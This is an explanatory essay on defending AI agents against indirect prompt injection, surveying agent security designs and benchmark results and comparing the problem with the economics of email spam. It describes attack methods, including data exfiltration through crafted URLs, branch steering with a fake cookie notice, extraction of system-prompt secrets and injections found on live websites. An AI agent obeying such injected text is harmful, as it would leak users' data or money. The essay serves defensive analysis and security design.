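The ordinary agent fell to 152 attacks without policies, and no attacks succeeded with them, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had scored wrongly. But FIDES completed far fewer tasks, averaging 50 per cent across the four settings, compared with 84 per cent for the undefended agent. A better model reduced the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

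### Simpler designs for narrower agents

An agent with a narrow job may not need an interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do |
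|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
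| Dual model | A model with tools directs one that reads outside text | Change a value that the first model passes on unread |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Change data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Act through any text that remains |

For example, an agent might have to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads the files and also sends the email, instructions in a malicious file can make it send other documents to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Instructions in a malicious file can then get that file included among the invoices, which its author could also have done by making it look like one.

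Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until models can reliably resist injections, an agent should do no more than two of these three things in one session: process untrusted input, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that does all three needs supervision by a person or another reliable check.

An email assistant normally has all three capabilities: it reads mail from untrusted senders, has access to private data, and can write to anyone. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or require approval before it writes to anyone new. Each restriction makes the assistant less useful. Limiting it to trusted senders also fails if an attacker takes over a friend's account. Meta allows an agent to change which of these capabilities it has during a task.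 For instance, it could browse the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

### Checks where the data leaves

OpenAI applies a similar idea to individual actions, using a method called source-sink analysis. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as an incoming email. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link. The attacker needs both, so a developer who can't make every source safe can still guard the sinks.

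Following a link can leak data because the URL can contain it. An injection might tell an agent to open a page at forger.example and put the user's home address at the end of the URL. The attacker's server then records the home address, even if the page is blank. Remote images in email leaked information in almost the same way.

OpenAI's Safe Url is designed to detect when a link would send a third party information from the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI uses the same mechanism for page visits in its Atlas browser and for searches in Deep Research. OpenAI says training stops most of the attacks it knows about, so Safe Url handles the rare cases in which an attack convinces the model.

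OpenAI compares this to customer service. A company expects some customers to lie to its staff about refunds, so its software limits how much an employee can give away. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends putting such limits as close as possible to the effect. The payment system should enforce the spending limit, for example, and the code repository should block unsafe changes. A spending limit alone is often too crude. In one of the guide's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be acceptable, but nobody asked the agent to sign a new contract.

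Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested a very simple check of this kind. They put three secrets, including a login token, in a model's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them, sending ten messages per round and revising them after each. Warnings in the prompt failed after 49 rounds, and a filter on incoming messages failed after 39. Among the defences that relied on the model, repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted longest, but it failed after 277 rounds. Only set-ups with an output check in ordinary code held. The check blocked any reply that contained text from the system prompt, and the researchers recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

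That zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Deep and colleagues detected leaks by searching replies for the same kind of exact text the filter blocked. If the model had spelled out a secret letter by letter or encoded it, both the filter and the scoring could have missed it. The attacker also wrote to the model directly, and the test measured leaked secrets, not harmful actions by an agent. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. The experiment supports using code to check replies for a short list of known secrets, but a program can't list every sentence that would reveal a salary or every payment a user would regret.

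### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Tasks that require the agent to follow instructions it finds, such as those attached to a bill, are a particular problem for these designs because a plan made in advance can't include steps that nobody knows yet. Costa and colleagues count only 5 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks as this kind, but about 43 per cent of its banking and Slack tasks. FIDES refused many of the banking tasks, as its policies required.

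Wang and colleagues concluded that 34 of the 41 defences they surveyed can't handle such tasks. They also built a test of only these tasks and ran it with GPT-4o-mini. Progent, a system that enforces written rules on tool calls, stopped nearly all attempts to switch the agent to an unauthorised tool, but the agent completed fewer than 30 per cent of the ordinary tasks. Attacks that changed an account number or falsified a condition still worked about as well as before, because the rules allowed the resulting tool calls.

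Defenders reply that many tasks are more predictable than they look. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it writes a program with a branch for each situation it can predict, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo.

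With the separation, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 28 per cent of 109 tasks on its first attempt, but 57 per cent when allowed five attempts. It had completed all 109 without the separation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a way to merge five candidate plans into one, so that the agent can complete in one attempt some tasks that would otherwise take several.

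Attackers can also exploit branches in a plan. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. In this attack, which they call branch steering, the attacker can't add a step to the plan but can choose among the steps it contains. The extra checks the researchers tried didn't reliably prevent it.

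### False answers, tired users and the work of writing rules

An injection can also do harm without any tool call, for example by making a summary leave out a complaint or getting an agent to recommend the wrong apartment. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and Meta's rule doesn't cover misinformation in an answer. A stricter policy could forbid untrusted text in the summary, but then the agent couldn't summarise strangers' mail. Email's limits didn't stop lies either, but the reader of an email at least sees the original words. An agent that shows the passages behind its answer would give its user some of the same protection.

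Many designs ask the user whenever a rule would block an action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and Meta says its own rule can fail if, for example, a user blindly confirms a warning. Labels can reduce the number of questions, because the software needs to ask only when untrusted text would affect something important. OpenAI advises showing the reviewer the exact effect and destination, not just the name of a familiar service. For the worst actions, the history of Office macros suggests removing the easy way to approve. Office had asked users for permission for years, and the block became effective when Microsoft removed the button that let them easily enable macros.

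Somebody also has to write the rules. Wang and colleagues found that 10 of the 41 defences depend on users for tasks such as writing policies or approving data transfers. CaMeL needs a description of every tool's output format, because the privileged model writes code for data it will never see. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies as "procedural and temporally local", meaning that each is code that checks one moment in a task. For example, a rule that allows any payment under 300 euros would allow ten in a row.

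For agents with well-defined tools, this work seems manageable. Costa and colleagues used three general policies for all four AgentDojo settings, and Peters-Gill and colleagues regard the tool descriptions as a modest, one-time job for the developer. The work is much harder for agents that use a screen. A tool called "send_email" has an obvious meaning, but a click at a certain point might log the user in or delete a file, and a policy can't distinguish between the two without information about what is on the screen.

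### Whether developers will accept the cost

When an agent's work is narrow, developers have little reason to repeat email's decades of open attachments before limiting what a message can cause. A company that uses an agent to sort invoices knows which files the agent should read and where the results should go, so it can plan the steps in advance and set the payment system to reject everything else.

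General assistants are different because people value them for handling requests that nobody anticipated. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, an ordinary agent running GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. A developer looking only at that result would see little reason to add CaMeL and lose 13 points of usefulness, even though the test used fixed attacks and adaptive attackers have beaten every leading model. Customers also discourage such defenses. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can drive people to tools with less oversight, and Microsoft's pause over macros shows that even a very large company hesitates when a safer default interrupts people's work.

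Developers of general assistants will therefore probably keep relying on training and filters for most of what their agents read, and put firm limits on a few actions such as payments, deletions and sending private data to new recipients. Email developed similarly, with filters for ordinary messages and fixed rules for programs and macros. Stricter separation is also becoming more practical as models get better at planning, so more agents may be able to use it. For now, a developer who gives a general assistant access to a bank account should assume that some injections will succeed, and set the payment limit accordingly.

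## Why spam became bearable, and whether agents can count on the same

The security firm Kaspersky still classed about 47 per cent of the world's email as spam in 2024. Most people rarely think about it, because filters and blocklists remove nearly all of it and deleting the rest takes a few seconds. Spam also earned so little per message that each improvement in defence cut into the sender's profit. A successful injection can earn an attacker much more than a spam message and do much more harm, so the defences that made spam bearable may not do the same for injections.

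### What a spammer earned

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured the income from spam by infiltrating Storm, a large botnet. They ran eight of the machines that relayed orders from Storm's owners to the computers sending the spam. They replaced the links in some of those orders, so anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. The copy took no card details, and they counted a sale when a visitor reached the payment page.

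In 26 days, Storm sent almost 350 million of these pharmacy emails. They produced 28 sales worth $2,731.88, or one sale for every 12.5 million emails. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had seen about 1.5 per cent of the botnet, so the whole campaign probably brought in around $7,000 a day.

A campaign makes money if

d × r × v > c

where d is the share of messages that reach an inbox, r is the share of those that lead to a sale, v is the spammer's profit on a sale, and c is the cost of sending one message. Storm's emails brought in about $7.80 per million, and the pharmacy probably kept half of that. Hiring someone else to send a million emails cost a little under $80 at the time, roughly twenty times what the spammer would have earned. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's owners were probably running the pharmacy campaign themselves, since they had no such fee to pay.

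Filters reduce d, the share of spam that gets delivered, and they don't need to be perfect because spammers' profit margins are so thin. Kanich and colleagues also had Storm send its spam to test accounts. About 7 in every 100,000 pharmacy emails reached a Gmail inbox and about 2 in 100,000 reached a Yahoo inbox, while none reached a Hotmail inbox. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through 131 in 100,000. One blocklist included 81 per cent of the sending computers at some point, and half of those it added during the study were listed within an hour and a half of receiving their orders to send spam.

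These figures come from one botnet over a few weeks, and Kanich and colleagues warned other researchers against applying its sales rate elsewhere. The figures also show why spam survived, since one sale per 12.5 million emails is enough when sending them costs almost nothing.

### Three banks

Many of the same researchers then looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010. They traced who had registered the domains and who hosted the shops, and placed more than 100 orders for drugs, pirated software and copies of luxury watches.

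Domains cost less than a dollar each in bulk, and a host that ignored complaints charged as little as $30 a month. A spammer who lost either could replace it the same day. But the shops advertised in the spam needed to take credit cards, and few banks would handle their payments. Just three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for more than 95 per cent of the advertised goods. Opening a new merchant account took at least five days, even through a middleman. When the researchers kept ordering for four more months, they found only one new bank.

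Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments to these banks. Investigators could identify a shop's new bank with a single test purchase, faster than the shop could find another one. Virus Bulletin cautioned in *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) that closing the three banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

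The most famous of those blows came in November 2008, when network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose servers controlled several large botnets. Worldwide spam fell by roughly half or more almost overnight, but it was back to its old level by the following spring. Pressure on banks seems to have had a longer effect. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how brand owners made test purchases and reported the shops to Visa and Mastercard. Banks closed merchant accounts, and some of the businesses behind the shops shut down, while others found new banks or disguised their payments. Microsoft and the police were also dismantling botnets in those years, so nobody can say how much of the later fall in spam was due to the pressure on banks.

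The spammers had this weakness because they were running shops. Virus Bulletin noted that almost every completed order led to a delivery. Someone who uses an injection to steal a mailbox has no customers to charge, so they don't need a merchant account.

### The promise to end spam by 2006

In January 2004, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told an audience at Davos that "two years from now, spam will be solved." According to CBS News' *Gates*, he described three cures. A sender might have to solve a puzzle that only a person could solve, or the sender's computer might have to do a calculation that would take too much computing to repeat millions of times. In the third, which he thought most promising, strangers would risk a small payment with each email, and the recipient would collect it only if the message was unwanted.

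None of these became a normal part of email. Cluley, in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*, points out that Microsoft itself later put spam at 97 per cent of all email sent, though most of that spam never reached a reader. Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam* quotes a Microsoft spokesman who promised, more modestly, that spam would fall to "a very manageable level" and be almost an afterthought. Filters, blocklists and authentication, rather than postage, made this true for most people, though it took longer than two years.

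### Why computational postage failed

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring senders to do a computation for each email. In Hashcash, the best-known version, the sender's computer hashes the recipient's address, the time and a number together, changing the number until the hash starts with enough zeros. Finding such a number takes many attempts, but the recipient can check it with one. Because the address is part of the puzzle, a spammer can't reuse the answer for somebody else.

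Laurie and Clayton, in *Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about a dollar a day to run, including electricity and its internet connection. The spammer would want to earn another dollar a day from it. If advertisers paid 0.1 cents per email, as they once had, 2,000 emails a day would bring in those two dollars. To hold the spammer to that number, each puzzle would have to take

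86,400 seconds ÷ 2,000 = 43.2 seconds

The average computer sent about 60 emails a day that would need a puzzle, well below this limit. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even the fairest puzzles then available ran four times faster on some computers than on others. A slow machine would therefore be limited to 500 emails a day, about eight times the average.

Spammers could also steal the computing time. Suppose they controlled a million hijacked computers, and the aim was to hold spam to 1 per cent of the 25 billion legitimate emails sent each day. That allows 250 million spam messages, or 250 per hijacked computer, so each puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes. Laurie and Clayton compared this limit of 250 emails a day with the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. On a single day, 1.56 per cent of them exceeded it with legitimate email. Many people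 also switched on their computers only when they wanted to send mail, so the hourly limit matters too. It is about ten emails, and 13 per cent of customers exceeded that.

The scheme needed honest senders to have far more computing power per message than spammers, but hijacked computers gave spammers about as much as honest senders had. According to CircleID, Dwork agreed that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable. Laurie and Clayton accepted that a system could excuse known senders from the puzzle, but expected the exceptions to make it complicated and fragile.

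Criminals could evade a similar charge on agents' messages in the same way. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes the Bissa Scanner campaign, in which attackers stole login details for AI services and other accounts from more than 30,000 files that developers had left exposed online. Criminals resell such logins, so someone else often pays for the computing.

### Authentication needed somebody to insist

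SPF, DKIM and DMARC had none of the economic flaws of postage, but they spread slowly. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues found in *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (2015) that only 1.1 per cent of more than 700,000 mail servers had a DMARC policy, three years after the large providers introduced it. Domain owners and receivers were waiting for each other. A domain owner had to do months of work and risk losing legitimate mail, and gained little while few receivers enforced the result. A receiver couldn't reject unauthenticated mail without losing messages its users wanted, because so many honest senders had no authentication.

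The large mailbox providers could break this deadlock because few businesses can do without customers who use Gmail. From February 2024, Google required senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record, and use a From address whose domain aligned with the one checked by SPF or DKIM. They also had to include a one-click way to unsubscribe in marketing mail and keep spam complaints below 0.3 per cent. Yahoo introduced nearly identical rules at the same time. In May 2025, Microsoft began to require SPF, DKIM and DMARC from domains that sent more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com.

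Google later said that Gmail received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65 per cent. That is Google's own count, but it is a large change for one year, after two decades in which many domain owners ignored email authentication even though it was available.

The rules did less to stop forgery than the figure might suggest. All three companies accept a DMARC policy of "none", so a bulk sender can comply without asking anyone to block forged mail in its name. Most current counts of domains with stricter policies come from companies that sell DMARC services, which benefit when adoption looks alarmingly low. The US government demanded more of its own domains, ordering civilian agencies in 2017 to move to a policy of "reject" within one year.

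### What small senders lost

The same concentration that made these rules effective also hurt people who run their own mail servers. A large provider judges a sender by its record, and a server that sends thirty messages a week has almost no record. It may also share a range of IP addresses with a spammer. The Spanish programmer Carlos Fenollosa stopped running his own server in 2022, after 23 years, because large providers kept rejecting his mail or filing it as spam, and he had no practical way to appeal.

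Small senders don't have to meet the requirements for bulk mail, though Gmail still expects SPF or DKIM from them. Many pay a large company to send their mail, which gives that company even more of the traffic. Email is still an open standard, but a newcomer now needs a few companies to accept its mail in order to reach most readers.

### Ten adverts and ten chances to leak a mailbox

Suppose attackers send 10,000 hostile messages, and a defence stops 99.9 per cent of them. Ten get through. If they are adverts, each takes about five seconds to delete, so deleting all ten costs someone whose time is worth $20 an hour about 28 cents.

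Now suppose that all ten contain injections, and that an agent leaks the user's mailbox if it obeys one. The result depends on how often the agent obeys:

| Chance that the agent obeys one message | Chance of at least one leak from ten messages |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% |
| 2% | 18% |
| 8% | 57% |

The first row matches a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 in the Gray Swan test. The table assumes independent attempts, so it overstates the risk from ten copies of the same text.

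Even the most resistant agent in the table does badly in a comparison with spam. If a leaked mailbox costs its owner $1,000, which is a modest guess, the ten messages cost on average

10 × 0.002 × $1,000 = $20

That is 72 times the cost of the adverts. For injections to cost no more than spam, limits on what the agent can send and to whom would have to prevent about 71 of every 72 remaining leaks. Requiring approval before an agent emails a new address might do that. Another filter is less likely to, because these injections have already passed one.

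The average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. One leak can make someone lose their savings or their job, and may expose everyone who ever wrote to them, while ten adverts only annoy ten people slightly.

### What attackers have put on the web so far

Counts from 2026 found many injections on the web but few competent attempts to steal anything. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases such as "if you are an AI". Its Gemini model then sorted the matches, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and instructions for AI to stay away. One injection sent agents to a page that never finished loading.

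Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and they looked like experiments by individual site owners. A few pages contained instructions for an agent to delete all the files on its user's computer, but Google thought the example it published was unlikely to work. Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the number of cases behind that percentage, so we can't tell from it how large the problem is.

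Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang did publish their counts, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the same archive for 3,963 phrases and checked every match, in groups or one by one. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Searches of two other databases brought the total to about 15,300 injections. Of these, 95 per cent came from 54 templates, and the most common was an instruction to return random numbers.

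Many of these injections were meant to protect a site from AI. About 4,000 were written to stop models from using its content and about 3,000 to expose bots, while about 1,500 were written to improve somebody's reputation. Site operators wrote four fifths of the injections in the web archive, and only 220 came from visitors' comments and posts. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise such pages, the models followed the injected instructions in up to 8 per cent of trials with plain text, and in about 1 per cent or less when the input kept the page's structure.

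Both searches looked for familiar phrases on public pages. They would miss a polite request with no suspicious wording, anything on most social media sites, and every private email. They are therefore better evidence about crude injections than about the kind that defeated detectors in tests.

Security companies report more hostile activity. Check Point Research found that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 per cent of the prompts it observed. Long prompts are more typical of injections in documents and web pages, but length is only an indirect sign of them. Particle News' *Researchers confirm 10 live indirect prompt injections targeting AI agents* reports that Forcepoint found ten injections on live websites in April, including one that tried to send $5,000 through PayPal. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection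 is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint saw a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took that as a sign of organised tools.

Criminals already buy and sell AI tools. Check Point Research reports that services built for crime, such as WormGPT, became popular and then declined because buyers found them weak. A breach at WormGPT also exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 customers. Most criminals now misuse ordinary commercial models, and some sell ready-made instruction files that switch off a coding agent's safety rules. These products help criminals run their own agents, but there is much less evidence of a market in injections for hijacking other people's agents.

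### When an injection would pay

Spam's economics suggest that this could change quickly. At $80 per million emails sent, a spammer who earns $49 from each pharmacy sale needs one buyer in about 610,000 emails to break even. An attacker who gets $5,000 from each success needs only one in 62.5 million. At Storm's actual rate of one in 12.5 million, the spammer would lose money, while the attacker would earn five times the cost of sending.

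The attacker also has to find wording that works, which took dozens or hundreds of attempts in the tests described earlier. But this only has to be done once per campaign, and stolen AI accounts can make it less expensive. A harder problem is finding enough victims whose agents can both read mail and move money. As long as few people have such agents, most injections will reach inboxes where no agent can carry them out. Google expects attacks to grow in number and quality, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of the work.

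Some of the old pressure on payments could still help. PayPal can freeze an account that receives suspicious transfers, and a bank can delay a first payment to a new recipient. Neither measure can undo the leak of a mailbox, and a thief who empties a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't need a bank.

### Who can see the attacks and set the rules

Like large mail providers, the biggest agent developers handle traffic from millions of people, so they could notice when the same strange instruction appears in many tool results. Google can also search web pages for injections before an agent visits them, although a dishonest site can show Google's crawler one page and an agent another. But developers often promise business customers not to examine their data, and an agent that runs on its owner's computer may send its developer nothing. An attack on one company's payment agent may also appear only once,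 leaving developers no other copy to compare it with.

A few developers could set rules much as Google and Yahoo did in 2024, by refusing to connect their agents to tools that don't sign their replies or don't label text written by strangers. Toolmakers would have a strong reason to comply if their customers used those agents. The rules would also give the developers power over which tools succeed, and a small toolmaker might end up in Fenollosa's position. But people who found the rules inconvenient could switch to an agent without them, whereas a business can't choose which mail provider its customers use.

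Developers are best placed to defend AI agents against injected instructions, but they may not have the strongest reason to. Spam filled mail providers' disks and drove away their users, so they paid for filters without being forced to. If an agent leaks a company's files, the company and its customers bear most of the loss, and they may never trace it to the agent. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection "is not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on". Developers will have to keep paying for defences for years, and they are more likely to do so if contracts or courts make them share the losses when an agent fails.
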